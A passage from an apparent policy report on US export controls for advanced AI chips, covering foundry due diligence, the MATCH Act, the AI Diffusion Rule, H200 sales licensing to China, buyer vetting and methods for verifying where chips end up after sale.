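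Estimates of how many Ascend dies Huawei obtained from TSMC vary widely. SemiAnalysis initially wrote of thousands of wafers, far fewer than the tens of thousands that SMIC was making for Huawei. A later report, covered in Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC*, said that Huawei had obtained two million dies through shell companies. A wafer holds roughly 80 dies of this size, so two million would take about 25,000 wafers even if every die worked, an amount comparable to SMIC's production for Huawei.

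Huawei can combine two dies in one processor. Tom's Hardware reports that two million dies would make a million processors, or 750,000 if a quarter fail in packaging. It disputed that the dies went into the newer Ascend 910C and said SMIC made that chip. TechInsights later found TSMC dies in several 910C samples, which is better evidence because it comes from the chips themselves. Huawei appears to have still been using its TSMC dies about a year after TSMC cut off Sophgo.

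In January 2025 the US government put 16 companies on the Entity List, including Sophgo, which it suspected of helping Huawei get the chips. It also listed PowerAir, a Singapore-based company, after the *South China Morning Post* reported concerns about it, according to The Edge Singapore. TSMC has since warned that it may face investigations and penalties if it or its business partners break export rules (quoted in Tom's Hardware, *TSMC says it cannot guarantee that its chips don't end up in China*).

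### The foundry due diligence rule

In its 2023 guidance, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had already told foundries to treat an order for a product with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory as a warning sign. By January 2025, BIS had concluded that chips with fewer transistors could also reach the 3A090 limits. A customer could even order a die with just under 50 billion transistors and have another company package it into a more powerful product, which the foundry would never see.

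The foundry due diligence rule, published on 16 January 2025, therefore changed the starting assumption. When a foundry or packaging contractor exports a logic chip made with a 16/14-nanometre or more advanced process, or with non-planar transistors, BIS presumes that the chip falls under 3A090.a and is meant for data centers. The company then has to treat it as a controlled chip unless one of three things is true:

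- **The designer is trusted.** BIS has either approved the designer or counts it as "authorized" under criteria in the rule.
- **The foundry packages the chip itself,** outside China and other arms-embargoed countries, and attests that the finished package is below the transistor limit.
- **A packaging contractor approved by BIS** packages the chip and makes the same attestation.

The limit is 30 billion transistors, with the later increases described above for packages without HBM. To estimate the count, the company multiplies the area of each die by the number of transistors the process can fit in a square millimetre, then adds the results for all the dies in the package. At about 90 million transistors per square millimetre, typical of a 7-nanometre process, 30 billion transistors take up about 330 mm². The Ascend 910B's main die is about twice that size. Under the new rule, TSMC could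 not have relied on Sophgo's description of the chip and would have needed a license to ship it.

A factory can check the facts this test uses, but the test is crude because it counts transistors in a laptop processor the same as those in an AI chip. Apple's M3 Max laptop chip, for example, has 92 billion. The list of approved designers addresses many such cases. BIS started it with 33 companies, including Apple, Nvidia, Tesla and Boeing. It also approved 24 packaging contractors.

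Designers that are not on the approved list can be authorized if they are based in Taiwan or a country that BIS considers low-risk, and have no Chinese parent. They must give the foundry information about themselves, which the foundry passes to BIS every quarter along with the type and number of chips sold. The foundry also fills in a know-your-customer form, with questions such as whether the final destination is a freight company or whether anyone seems to be paying too much. BIS put the reporting duty on foundries because only a few can make such chips, while there are many designers and packagers.

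Authorization was meant to be temporary. From 13 April 2026, a designer would have had to apply for approval and could remain authorized for only 180 days after applying. Days before that date, BIS postponed this requirement to 31 December 2026 to give companies more time to apply and itself more time to process the applications. BIS estimated in *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) that the delay would lead to 20 more approved designers. If BIS does not extend the date again, many smaller companies will soon depend on how fast it processes their applications.

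The November 2026 rule removed two of the three options for some designers. Foundries and packagers can no longer use their own transistor counts to clear a chip if the designer or its ultimate parent is based in China, Russia or certain other countries of concern, or in Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil. According to an article in South Korea's *Electronic Times*, *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026), the change is meant to stop Chinese-backed companies in Southeast Asia from splitting a design into chips below the transistor limit and ordering them from Korean or Taiwanese foundries.

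Until November, Samsung could, for example, make and package a chip with 10 billion transistors for a start-up in Singapore, count the transistors and ship the chip without a license. Now Samsung needs a license to send the chip unless BIS has approved the start-up. 이 reports that small designers without approved status were the main users of the old options, and that the change may hurt Samsung's foundry business and Korean packagers.

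The effect on Chinese designers could be much wider. BIS keeps companies with Chinese headquarters or parent companies off its approved list, so none of the three options is open to them. Read literally, the rule would require a license even for a modest Chinese phone or car chip if a foreign foundry makes it with an advanced process. The rule would also push those designers toward SMIC, whose capacity depends on imported machines.

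### The MATCH Act and the allies

The United States cannot cut off the supply of those machines by itself, because the Netherlands and Japan make some that no American company can replace. When BIS extended the direct product rule to more foreign-made chip tools in December 2024, it exempted both countries, which had their own controls. American lawmakers from both parties consider those controls too weak. In a statement published by Senate Democrats, the Republican senator Pete Ricketts described the current system as a patchwork of restrictions on individual companies and said China uses front companies to avoid them. He also argued that US limits on chipmaking equipment are stricter than those of close allies.

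The Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act, or MATCH Act, would address both complaints. It would ban exports of DUV lithography machines to the whole of China and name five Chinese chip companies in the law itself, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*. Allies would have 150 days to adopt equivalent controls. If they did not, the Commerce Department would have to apply American controls to their equipment. The bill also covers servicing. Machines already in Chinese plants need spare parts and repairs, so the bill would have an effect sooner than a ban on new sales alone.

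ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* calls the act Congress's first major attempt to write export controls into law, a task it has usually left to the executive branch. If the act passed, a president could no longer give up these limits in negotiations, as happened with limits on design software in 2025. But Congress would have to pass another law to correct a badly drawn limit, and BIS has had to revise its own chip limits after companies designed chips to get around them.

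Lawmakers introduced the MATCH Act in the House on 2 April 2026, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced it on 22 April, according to AIP's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act of 2026* (2026). *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reports that in July lawmakers moved to add three China-focused export-control measures to the annual defense bill, and Beijing protested. The MATCH Act appears to be one of the three. On 3 December, Senator Tim Scott gave the last approval needed to attach three export-control bills to the defense package, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). Congress had not yet passed the final package.

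The Dutch government opposes the bill. Its foreign ministry called cross-border measures "unacceptable between partners" and said each country should set its own export rules, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*. China provided nearly a third of ASML's revenue in 2025, and IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) estimates that up to $9 billion in sales is at risk. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, who has a commercial interest in the matter, argues that further limits would make Chinese companies develop their own machines faster. But China already has strong reasons to replace ASML, which has never shipped it an EUV machine, so it is unclear how much another ban would add to them.

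Other allies matter at other stages of the supply chain. Japan's Tokyo Electron makes nearly all the machines that coat wafers for EUV lithography, and South Korea is home to two of the three HBM suppliers. Taiwan added Huawei and SMIC to its own export-control list in June 2025, so its officials can now enforce domestic law against companies that supply the two firms.

Washington has considerable leverage over ASML because the company makes its machines' light sources in San Diego. US officials could threaten to withhold American parts or fine the company. But the bill would also require checking whether engineers are still repairing machines inside Chinese factories. To do that, US officials would need ASML's service records and, most likely, the Dutch government's help.

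## Licensing buyers and destinations

Most companies that want AI chips don't concern the US government, so it needs a way to identify the few that do. It can sort buyers by country, location of headquarters or ultimate parent, end use, or whether officials have vetted them in advance, and it can set a quota for each country. US rules have used all five methods, often in combination.

### Five ways to sort buyers

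| Basis | What someone has to find out | How a prohibited buyer can get around it | US example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | Where the chips will go | Take delivery next door and move the chips later | License requirement for China |
| Headquarters or ultimate parent | Who owns the buyer | Hide the owner behind a new company | Headquarters test of 2023 |
| End use | What the chips will do | State a false purpose, or change it later | Supercomputer rule |
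| Trusted-buyer status | Whether the buyer's record and security are good enough | Pass the vetting, then misuse the chips | Data Center Validated End User program |
| National quota | How much the country has already received | Buy in a country with quota to spare | AI Diffusion Rule |

A rule based on the destination country is the easiest to follow because the seller needs only a delivery address, but it treats a university and a front company in the same city alike. If the rule is based on where the buyer is headquartered, a Chinese company cannot avoid it by opening an office in Malaysia, but the seller has to trace ownership through company registers in several countries. A rule based on end use addresses governments' concerns most directly, but compliance is the hardest to verify because the buyer can change how it uses the chips after delivery.

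Vetting moves much of the work from the seller to the government. Under the Data Center Validated End User program, which BIS created in 2024, an approved operator can receive chips without a separate license for each shipment. In return, it must keep inventory logs and report twice a year, as Avellar and Grunewald explain in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026). Only a quota limits the total number of chips a country can accumulate, and to enforce it someone has to add up every supplier's sales to that country.

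Permission to sell comes in several legal forms. An individual license covers specified goods for a named buyer and usually lasts four years. A license exception is a standing permission that any seller may use if the sale meets its conditions. Validated end-user status is also a standing permission, but it belongs to one buyer. BIS can also write to individual companies to require a license for goods that don't need one under the published rules, as it did with makers of chip-design software in May 2025.

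### The AI Diffusion Rule

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 was the most ambitious attempt to combine these methods. It required a license for advanced chips almost everywhere and set out who was exempt. It divided countries into three groups. Companies from the United States and 18 partners, including Japan, Taiwan and the United Kingdom, could buy chips for use in those countries with few limits. BIS would apply a presumption of denial to licenses for China and the other arms-embargoed countries. All other countries, including India, Israel, Poland and Singapore, fell in between.

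Buyers in the middle group had four main routes:

- A small buyer could use an exception for up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s.
- Larger buyers could apply for individual licenses, which counted against a national allocation of 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027, or about 50,000 H100s.
- A company that passed a security review could become a "national" validated end user, with a separate limit in each country that rose to about 320,000 H100s by the end of 2027.
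- A company based in the first group could become a "universal" validated end user and build data centers in most of the world. It had to keep at least 75 percent of its AI computing power in first-group countries and could put no more than 7 percent in any one country outside them. An American company also had to keep half of its total at home.

An American cloud company that owned the equivalent of a million H100s could have placed up to 250,000 of them outside the first group, with no more than 70,000 in India. These limits would have kept the largest clusters in the United States and allied countries while letting other countries build smaller ones.

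BIS set the quotas in TPP, so they would have covered fewer chips with each new generation. A national allocation of 50,000 H100s would have covered only about 20,000 B200s. The small-order exception was also open to fraud, because ten front companies could together have bought 17,000 H100s a year. A quota limits how many chips can be diverted through a country, but it does not help detect the diversion.

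Many companies and governments objected. Nvidia and Oracle said the rule would burden American exports. Microsoft warned that customers in the middle group would doubt they could rely on getting American chips and turn to China. That argument was weak in the short run, since Huawei had few chips to spare, but a country planning data centers for the 2030s might well have taken it seriously. The European Commission protested against the restrictions on the 17 of the European Union's 27 members that the rule put in the middle group.

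Most of the Diffusion Rule's duties were due to begin on 15 May 2025, according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. On 13 May, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, arguing that it would stifle innovation and damage relations with dozens of countries. BIS promised a replacement but left the old text in the regulations for another 18 months. The November 2026 rule removed most of it, including a classification for AI model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Morrison Foerster said the wait left companies unsure whether parts of the Diffusion Rule that restated earlier guidance were still valid.

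### What a seller must check

Much of a seller's liability depends on what it knows. The EAR defines "knowledge" to include awareness of a high probability that something is true or will happen. Officials can infer that awareness if a seller consciously disregards facts or deliberately avoids learning them. A distributor that strongly suspects its customer will forward servers to China therefore has knowledge under the EAR, even if the customer never says so.

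BIS's guidance turns this definition into a procedure. A seller that notices a "red flag," meaning any sign that a sale may be improper, has to ask questions before it ships. Traditional red flags include a customer with little business background, a product that does not fit the customer's line of work, and a freight company listed as the final destination. In May 2025 BIS added red flags specific to AI chips, such as a data center that cannot show it has enough power and cooling for them. Squire Patton Boggs, a law firm, counts eight further red flags in the December 2024 rule that also covered high-bandwidth memory.

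If there are no red flags, the seller may generally rely on what the customer tells it. This rule alone would reward sellers for staying ignorant, so the guidance also forbids "self-blinding", or deliberately avoiding information about a customer. For example, a sales manager may not tell staff to stop asking where a customer's data center is.

A careful seller classifies the chip and screens every party to the sale against the government's lists. It traces the buyer's ownership to the ultimate parent, gets a written statement of end use and compares that statement with the buyer's business. It must keep the records for five years.

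Avellar and Grunewald recommend that exporters use software to search corporate filings for links to restricted companies. They rate such enhanced KYC checks as moderately effective, and give a low rating to comparing a declared use with the buyer's line of business. Sellers cannot learn from any KYC check what happens after the sale. The checks also depend on the seller's diligence, and a seller loses revenue each time it turns a customer away. Avellar and Grunewald therefore suggest that BIS accredit independent auditors to review exporters' KYC work, though no such system exists yet.

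### How resale weakens liability

Nvidia sells some chips directly to large customers, but many pass through server makers such as Dell and Supermicro. From there they may go to one of a few big distributors, such as TD Synnex or Ingram Micro, and then to one of many small resellers around the world. According to Avellar and Grunewald, Nvidia and the server makers are not responsible for what a reseller does unless they know that it intends to divert the chips.

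Suppose a server goes from its maker to a distributor, then to a reseller in Singapore, then to a new company in Malaysia that sends it to China. If the reseller saw no red flags, the last company may be the only one that broke the law, and it probably has the least to lose.

BIS can fine foreign resellers, and the Justice Department can seek their extradition, but investigators usually need a foreign government's help to see the resellers' records. Avellar and Grunewald conclude that tracing documents through every resale would not be feasible. They would use document checks mainly to confirm that American companies and their foreign subsidiaries are not selling directly to prohibited customers.

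### The terms for selling H200s to China

President Trump announced in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell H200s to approved customers in China if the United States received 25 percent of the proceeds. The Bureau of Industry and Security set the licensing terms in a January 2026 rule. The bureau now reviews such sales case by case, instead of presuming denial, if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 is well within both limits. AMD's MI325X, with a TPP of about 20,900, is just under the first, and Nvidia's Blackwell chips exceed both.

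The more lenient licensing policy covers only exports from the United States to users in China or Macau. BIS still presumes it will deny a license if the chips would come from a third country, or if the buyer is a Chinese company's subsidiary elsewhere. Under the rules as written, a Chinese company has a better chance of getting H200s in Shanghai than in Singapore, even though American officials could probably inspect them more easily in Singapore.

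To qualify for case-by-case review, an applicant has to certify several things about the sale:

- Exports to China will not delay American orders or take factory capacity away from chips for American customers.
- The total TPP of the product sent to China and Macau will be no more than half of what American customers have received since the product's launch.
- The buyer is not a military or intelligence user and will not give such users remote access.
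- The buyer has KYC procedures and physical security, which the applicant must describe.
- An independent American laboratory will test a sample from each shipment in the United States.

The applicant must also list any remote users from China and seven other places. The volume condition lets Nvidia send China up to one H200 for every two that American customers have received. The Institute for Security and Technology cites an estimate that the terms would allow just under a million H200s, more than twice the number of comparable chips that Chinese factories were expected to make in 2026.

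The laboratory test is the most rigorous check in the rule, but it confirms only that a chip sold as an H200 performs like one. The conditions on the buyer matter more and are much harder to verify. The Institute for Security and Technology warns that a Chinese buyer can redirect chips after import or hide the real user behind a shell company, and that American officials have little leverage inside China.

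TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so a chip bound for China must first enter the United States for testing, and the importer pays a 25 percent tariff. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, which may explain why the government collects its share when the chips are imported. Mayer Brown notes that the tariff applies to covered chips bound for any foreign customer, even one in an allied country. Chips for American data centers, start-ups and research are exempt.

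### From approvals to deliveries

On 24 February 2026 a Commerce Department official told Congress that Nvidia had not yet sold any H200s to China (Bloomberg Government, *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says*, 2026). By July about ten Chinese companies had approval, but Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, described the number of chips shipped to mainland China and Hong Kong as "trivial" (Quaggin, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*, 2026). In August *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent. Beijing was discouraging purchases of American chips and limiting what could enter.

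The House Foreign Affairs Committee published the license records on 19 November. Between December 2025 and May 2026, BIS approved the sale of 879,868 Nvidia and AMD chips to China, out of 3.4 million that companies had applied to send, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD, as Deccan Chronicle also reported in *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026).

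All four companies are on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies, though some were added only after BIS had approved their licenses. Being on the list does not by itself bar a company from receiving a license. Chris McGuire, a former US official, said such companies received over 30 percent of the chips sent to China. The four approvals account for 31 percent of the chips approved, but most of the approved chips had not shipped. Stacy Rasgon, an analyst at Bernstein, saw the same records as a sign of restraint, because BIS had approved only about a quarter of what companies asked for.

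Nvidia's accounts give a better idea of how many chips were delivered. The company reported $2.4 billion in quarterly revenue from H200s and related chips in China. At an assumed price of $25,000 to $30,000 each, that is about 80,000 to 96,000 chips, or roughly a tenth of the number approved. Nvidia says it has since stopped shipping H200s to China.

*Nvidia China Chip Controls Undermined by Smuggling* (Mills, 2026), citing the *New York Times*, reported that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong in November. At the same prices, they would be worth at least $15 billion, which is hard to reconcile with the figures above. The number may include chips that customers had reserved but not yet paid for, or it may be wrong.

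### New Matrix and Maginfra

The *New York Times* also examined two little-known companies that reportedly received approval. *ABD, Nvidia çipleri için onay verdi* (Swanson, Huang and Bradsher, 2026), a Turkish translation of the investigation, describes New Matrix's registered address at the edge of Beijing as a bare shell with wires hanging where the lights should be. The company was 17 months old, and the building's directory did not list it. The Commerce Department had still allowed it to build H200s into AI computers.

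The office of the second company, Maginfra, was empty too. Executives of the two companies had links to firms under US sanctions for supplying the Chinese military, according to Tom's Hardware's *Two Chinese companies cleared to buy banned Nvidia AI chips*. Mills adds that Chinese corporate records linked New Matrix's owners to Wise Road Capital, an investment fund that BIS put on the Entity List in 2024.

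Most of this coverage is based on the same investigation, so it should count as one piece of evidence. The House records provide some independent support. Brian Mast, the Republican who chairs the committee, said that Nvidia named both companies in its applications, and he called them suspected "smuggling fronts". According to Inquisitr, the committee also found that Nvidia and AMD rated the risk of diversion as "low" in every application. But Mast said "if" when he discussed BIS having approved sales to the two companies, so his remarks do not establish what each license allowed.

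Nobody has shown publicly that either company diverted a chip, and a young company may simply have an unfinished office. But a new buyer with no visible business is a standard warning sign, and a single visit to the address would have revealed it.

The links to a blacklisted fund show another weakness. The Entity List's 50 percent ownership rule could cover a buyer like New Matrix if such a fund owned enough of it, but BIS suspended the rule during trade talks with China. BIS extended the suspension to 10 January 2027 in *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026).

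### The AI Overwatch Act

Congress already has some access to license decisions. According to the office of Congressman Gregory W. Meeks, the top Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 requires the Commerce Department to give licensing information to the chair or senior minority member of the relevant committee on request. The House committee used this law to publish the H200 records, but the approvals were at least six months old by then.

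The AI Overwatch Act, which Mast introduced in December 2025, would require the government to notify Congress 30 days before licensing chips classified under 3A090 or 4A090 for China, Russia, Iran and several other countries. The process is modeled on the review of foreign arms sales. Lawmakers could use the 30 days to question the buyer's identity or try to pass a measure to block the license, though the president could veto that measure. According to Tom's Hardware, the bill would also write existing performance limits into law, so that BIS could not relax them on its own.

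The committee approved the bill by 42 votes to 2 in January 2026, with one member voting present, according to Roll Call (2026). The White House opposed it. ArcaMax reported that David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, endorsed a post's claim that the bill would handicap the president's ability to position the United States against China. By early December the bill had not become law.

Thirty days' notice would probably have drawn attention to New Matrix, since reporters found the empty office without special powers. Notice would be less useful for judging a large, well-known buyer such as Tencent, because the facts about the company are mostly public and the dispute is over policy.

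### Overseas subsidiaries of Chinese companies

After the retreat from the Diffusion Rule, some sellers were unsure whether the headquarters test still applied, because the rule had moved the test to a different part of the regulations.

On 29 May 2026, an anonymous memo titled "The floodgates have quietly opened" began to circulate in Washington. It argued that Chinese companies could now buy the best American chips through their foreign subsidiaries. Two days later, BIS issued guidance that the license requirement had never stopped applying. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that some Trump administration officials privately believed their own policy had opened a loophole. They also argued over whether companies had used the loophole to send Blackwell chips to Chinese-linked firms in Malaysia and Singapore.

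If BIS is right about past sales, companies that sold to such subsidiaries without a license broke the law and may face penalties. Criminal cases would be difficult, though, because prosecutors would have to prove willful conduct at a time when officials themselves disagreed about what the law was. BIS could still seek civil fines. For new sales, the November 2026 rule ends the doubt by removing the Diffusion Rule's changes from the regulations and restoring the earlier requirements.

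### Five countries with a higher risk of diversion

The headquarters test works only if the seller can identify the buyer's parent company. The November 2026 rule therefore requires a license to send advanced chips to any buyer in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) thinks hidden buyers are common. BIS describes the five countries as having a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion", and the commerce secretary can add more after consulting other officials. Megaspeed, a company accused of moving about $2 billion worth of Nvidia hardware to China, is based in Singapore.

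The license requirement has a large exclusion for American companies. A sale to a buyer whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in the United States needs no license, as long as the seller reports it. If Microsoft and a Japanese cloud company both wanted B200s for data centers in Malaysia, only the Japanese company's supplier would have to apply.

The exclusion saves BIS a lot of paperwork because American cloud companies are among the biggest investors in the region. American courts can also reach these companies' assets and executives. But the exclusion gives them a commercial advantage over competitors from allied countries, some of which would have had similar privileges under the Diffusion Rule. A smuggler could also exploit it by registering a front company in Delaware as its own parent.

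Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, reported the requirement together with the rule's new limits on data centers that serve China. The country requirement is aimed at chips that are physically moved out of Malaysia, while the data center limits apply to chips that stay there and that Chinese customers use over the internet.

BIS also warned that countries which tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or a lower status in the export-control system. That may get more cooperation from Malaysia than a threat against one reseller would. But a smuggler can move to a sixth country faster than BIS can amend its list. The license requirement will help only if someone examines the applications closely, and BIS is short of staff and money. BIS has to enforce the rule, but its announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American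 Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), unusually describes the rule as written by and at the direction of the Treasury and the National Security Council.

### Sales inside the United States

None of these requirements applies when a Chinese-owned company buys chips in the United States and keeps them there, because a domestic sale is not an export. The American subsidiary of a company based in Beijing could order B200s for a data center in Virginia without a license. The seller would break export law only if it knew a violation was coming, such as the buyer shipping the chips abroad without a license.

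The parent company could then use the chips remotely from China. BIS said in a 2009 opinion, which it reaffirmed in 2014, that providing computing power over a network is not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The November rule narrows that position for chips in foreign data centers, where BIS can attach conditions to the export of the hardware. Experts consulted by the Institute for Security and Technology thought limits on foreign data centers were workable but limits on American ones raised separate legal questions.

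A sale inside the United States is less dangerous than the same sale in Malaysia, because American officials can get a warrant and seize the chips. But they first have to know the chips are there, and no law requires the seller to tell them.

One remedy would be to require a license for domestic sales to companies with a parent in China or another arms-embargoed country. Large sellers already trace the ownership of their foreign customers, so the extra work would be modest. Congress could create the requirement, and the president may also be able to impose it under the emergency powers used for financial sanctions. Those powers cover property in the United States in which foreigners have an interest. However, a front company with an American owner on paper would not need a license.

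Registration would cover more buyers and require less of each. Every company that bought more than a set amount of computing power would report who it was and where it would install the chips. The international registry that Sastry and colleagues discuss could include these purchases. If the threshold were 12 million TPP, the figure that the November rule uses for remote access, a company could buy about 750 H100s or 300 B200s before it had to file. The threshold would have to apply to the combined purchases of companies under common ownership, or buyers would split their orders. Officials could then notice if a month-old company with no data center bought 2,000 chips, and visit it before the chips reached a port.

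Licensing every large domestic purchase would give officials the most control, since they could refuse a sale before it happened. But American developers would then need permission to expand. At BIS's 2025 average of 62 days per application, each new data center could wait two months for its chips, which is a heavy burden if the aim is only to stop a small number of disguised buyers. The case for licensing is stronger if the government wants to enforce a limit on large training runs, because American developers are then the companies it has to regulate.

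## Checking where chips are after they are sold

A license specifies where chips may go, but BIS has "no reliable way" of knowing where they end up after the first export, according to Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress in AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*. Two studies from the second half of 2026 compare ways to find out. Avellar and Grunewald looked for methods that would take about a year or less to implement, and rated the effectiveness of each as low, medium or high. In the other study, *Tracking AI Chips*, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, asked whether each method is verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Jacob Feldgoise, one of the study's three authors, explained it in an interview with Tavenner (2026), *Should We Track AI Chips?*.

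| Method | Who would carry it out | Effectiveness, according to Avellar and Grunewald | Meets CSET's four criteria? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document tracing | Exporter, auditor or BIS | Low | Not among the methods reviewed |
| Video checks | Auditor or BIS | Medium | No |
| Random return requests | BIS or an auditor picks the chips, and the buyer ships them | High | No |
| On-site inspection | Auditor or BIS | High | Yes |
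| Ping-based location verification | Chipmaker sets it up, and the exporter or buyer runs it | High | Yes |

The auditors would be the same BIS-accredited firms that could review sellers' KYC checks.

### Following the paperwork

In document tracing, a checker picks a random sample of exported chips, collects the license, purchase order, invoice and end-use statement for each, and checks that the parties, quantities and destinations agree. The checker then compares the documents with the carrier's tracking data, the bill of lading and the receiving log of the warehouse where the chips arrived. Avellar and Grunewald think language models could do much of this reading, which would keep the cost down. BIS already has the authority to review such records, though it is unclear how systematically it does so.

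Document tracing can catch careless violations, such as when an invoice lists 500 servers but the warehouse receipt lists 300. It is poor at catching smugglers who forge documents or hide behind several companies. Official records also have gaps. Exporters file shipment details electronically with the US government only for goods that leave the United States, so a server shipped directly from Taiwan to Malaysia may not appear. Even complete and honest documents cover the chips only until they arrive, and the buyer can move them afterward.

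### A registry of serial numbers

An inspector who counts 800 chips in a data center cannot tell whether any are missing without knowing how many the owner bought. BIS can add up past shipments from license applications and export filings, but these records do not show what a site holds now. Only operators in the Data Center Validated End User program have to keep inventory logs.

Avellar and Grunewald therefore propose that BIS set up a central registry of chip serial numbers and owners. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, an earlier study from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), the think tank where Grunewald works, proposes also recording the site or country where each chip is in use. It compares the idea to the registers that mobile networks use to refuse service to stolen phones. The chipmaker could enter each serial number at the first sale, resellers could record later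 sales, and the final buyer could add the location. Most of the cost would come from this paperwork.

A registry would expose contradictions, such as two data centers reporting the same serial number or a reseller selling more servers than it bought. If customs officers seized a server, they could look up its last registered owner. But a registry contains only what companies report, so someone would still have to check the entries against the actual chips. A front company could register its chips correctly and then resell them without reporting the sale, and foreign resellers may not report at all unless their governments cooperate.

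### How many chips to check

An inspector can check a random sample of chips instead of every one. Suppose 5 percent of a buyer's chips are missing, and the inspector picks 60 serial numbers at random from the registry and looks for those chips. Each has a 95 percent chance of being there, so the chance that all 60 are there is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 5 percent. The inspector therefore has about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one chip missing, whether the buyer has 5,000 chips or 50,000.

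Detecting smaller losses takes much larger samples. To have the same 95 percent chance of detection, the inspector would need to check about 300 chips if 1 percent were missing and about 3,000 if 0.1 percent were. A sample of 60 would detect a 1 percent loss only 45 percent of the time. The inspector also has to draw the sample from a list of the chips sold, because a sample drawn from the racks would include only chips that are still there.

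A chip may be missing because it broke and was replaced, not because it was smuggled. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia A100s and H100s at an American supercomputing center, which replaced about 0.45 percent of them a year. At that rate, there is a 24 percent chance that an operator has legitimately replaced at least one chip in a sample of 60 sold a year ago. Inspectors would need repair records to tell replaced chips from smuggled ones.

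The calculation also assumes that a buyer diverts a small share of its chips. But a front company may pass on all of them. Checking one chip is then enough, and the hard part is choosing which company to check. If 10 of 1,000 buyers were fronts, visiting 60 buyers at random would give only a 46 percent chance of finding at least one front. BIS would do better to concentrate on new companies, large orders and countries where chips have disappeared before.

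### Video checks

An auditor can inspect a data center by video in two ways. The first uses fixed cameras that send continuous, encrypted video. Each camera has an identifying cryptographic certificate and is placed in view of another camera, so that anyone who tampers with one appears on the other. Nuclear inspectors use sealed cameras in a similar way. In the second, employees carry a camera through the building while the auditor directs them, for example to open a particular rack, read out serial numbers or hold up a code that was just made up.

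Before a visit or a video check, the company sends its license, its inventory with serial numbers and a map of its racks. Video costs less than a visit because nobody has to travel, and fixed cameras disturb the operator very little once installed.

The main weakness of video checks is forgery. Software can now generate a convincing live video of a data center that does not exist, and a real camera may show a genuine label on the wrong machine. Unexpected requests make both tricks harder. Avellar and Grunewald see video as a follow-up to earlier inspections or to warning signs found by other means. CSET rejected it for its poor security. An unprepared buyer will probably fail a video check, but a well-funded smuggling network has time to prepare.

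### Asking for a chip back

BIS could instead draw serial numbers at random from the registry and order the owners to send those chips to a nearby American embassy, consulate or commercial office within 24 to 48 hours. Staff there would check each chip's identity and send it back. An owner who missed the deadline would face an investigation or a visit.

Avellar and Grunewald argue that the burden would be small because data centers already swap out faulty chips and BIS could lend replacements. A 95 percent chance of detecting a 5 percent loss requires inspecting 60 chips. That would hardly matter to an owner of 100,000 chips, who already replaces about 450 a year, but an owner of 10,000 normally replaces only 45. Newer hardware could add to the burden because several processors share a board in Nvidia's 72-chip racks, so the operator might have to send the whole board.

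The embassies would need secure storage and staff who can recognize a fake, because an owner could put the right serial number on the wrong chip or send a replica. Meeting the deadline would not prove that a chip was already in the country, because a flight from southern China to Kuala Lumpur takes only a few hours, though moving chips through customs at short notice would be risky. Avellar and Grunewald suggest requiring owners to use a major courier such as FedEx or DHL, which would make it harder to ship from an unauthorized place. They would start in a few high-risk countries, such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia.

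They rate the method as highly effective, but CSET found that what it calls mail-in inspections are not secure enough. The method's effectiveness may depend on how thoroughly the staff test the chip. A replica could easily pass if staff only read its label, but switching the chip on and checking its built-in cryptographic identity would expose most replicas.

### Visiting the data center

An on-site inspection starts with the same documents as a video check, plus the names and credentials of the employees who will guide the inspectors. The inspectors check a random sample of serial numbers, compare the racks with the company's inventory, take photographs stamped with the time and place, and file a report with BIS. They can also spot problems that the documents may not show, such as a building with too little power for the chips it supposedly contains.

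Avellar and Grunewald rate inspections as highly effective but consider them too costly and labor-intensive for routine use, especially while BIS is short of staff. Inspectors can also be fooled. Prosecutors allege that defendants in a 2026 case showed inspectors dummy servers with copied labels, so inspectors need to check that the machines work. A visit announced well in advance shows only where the chips were that day.

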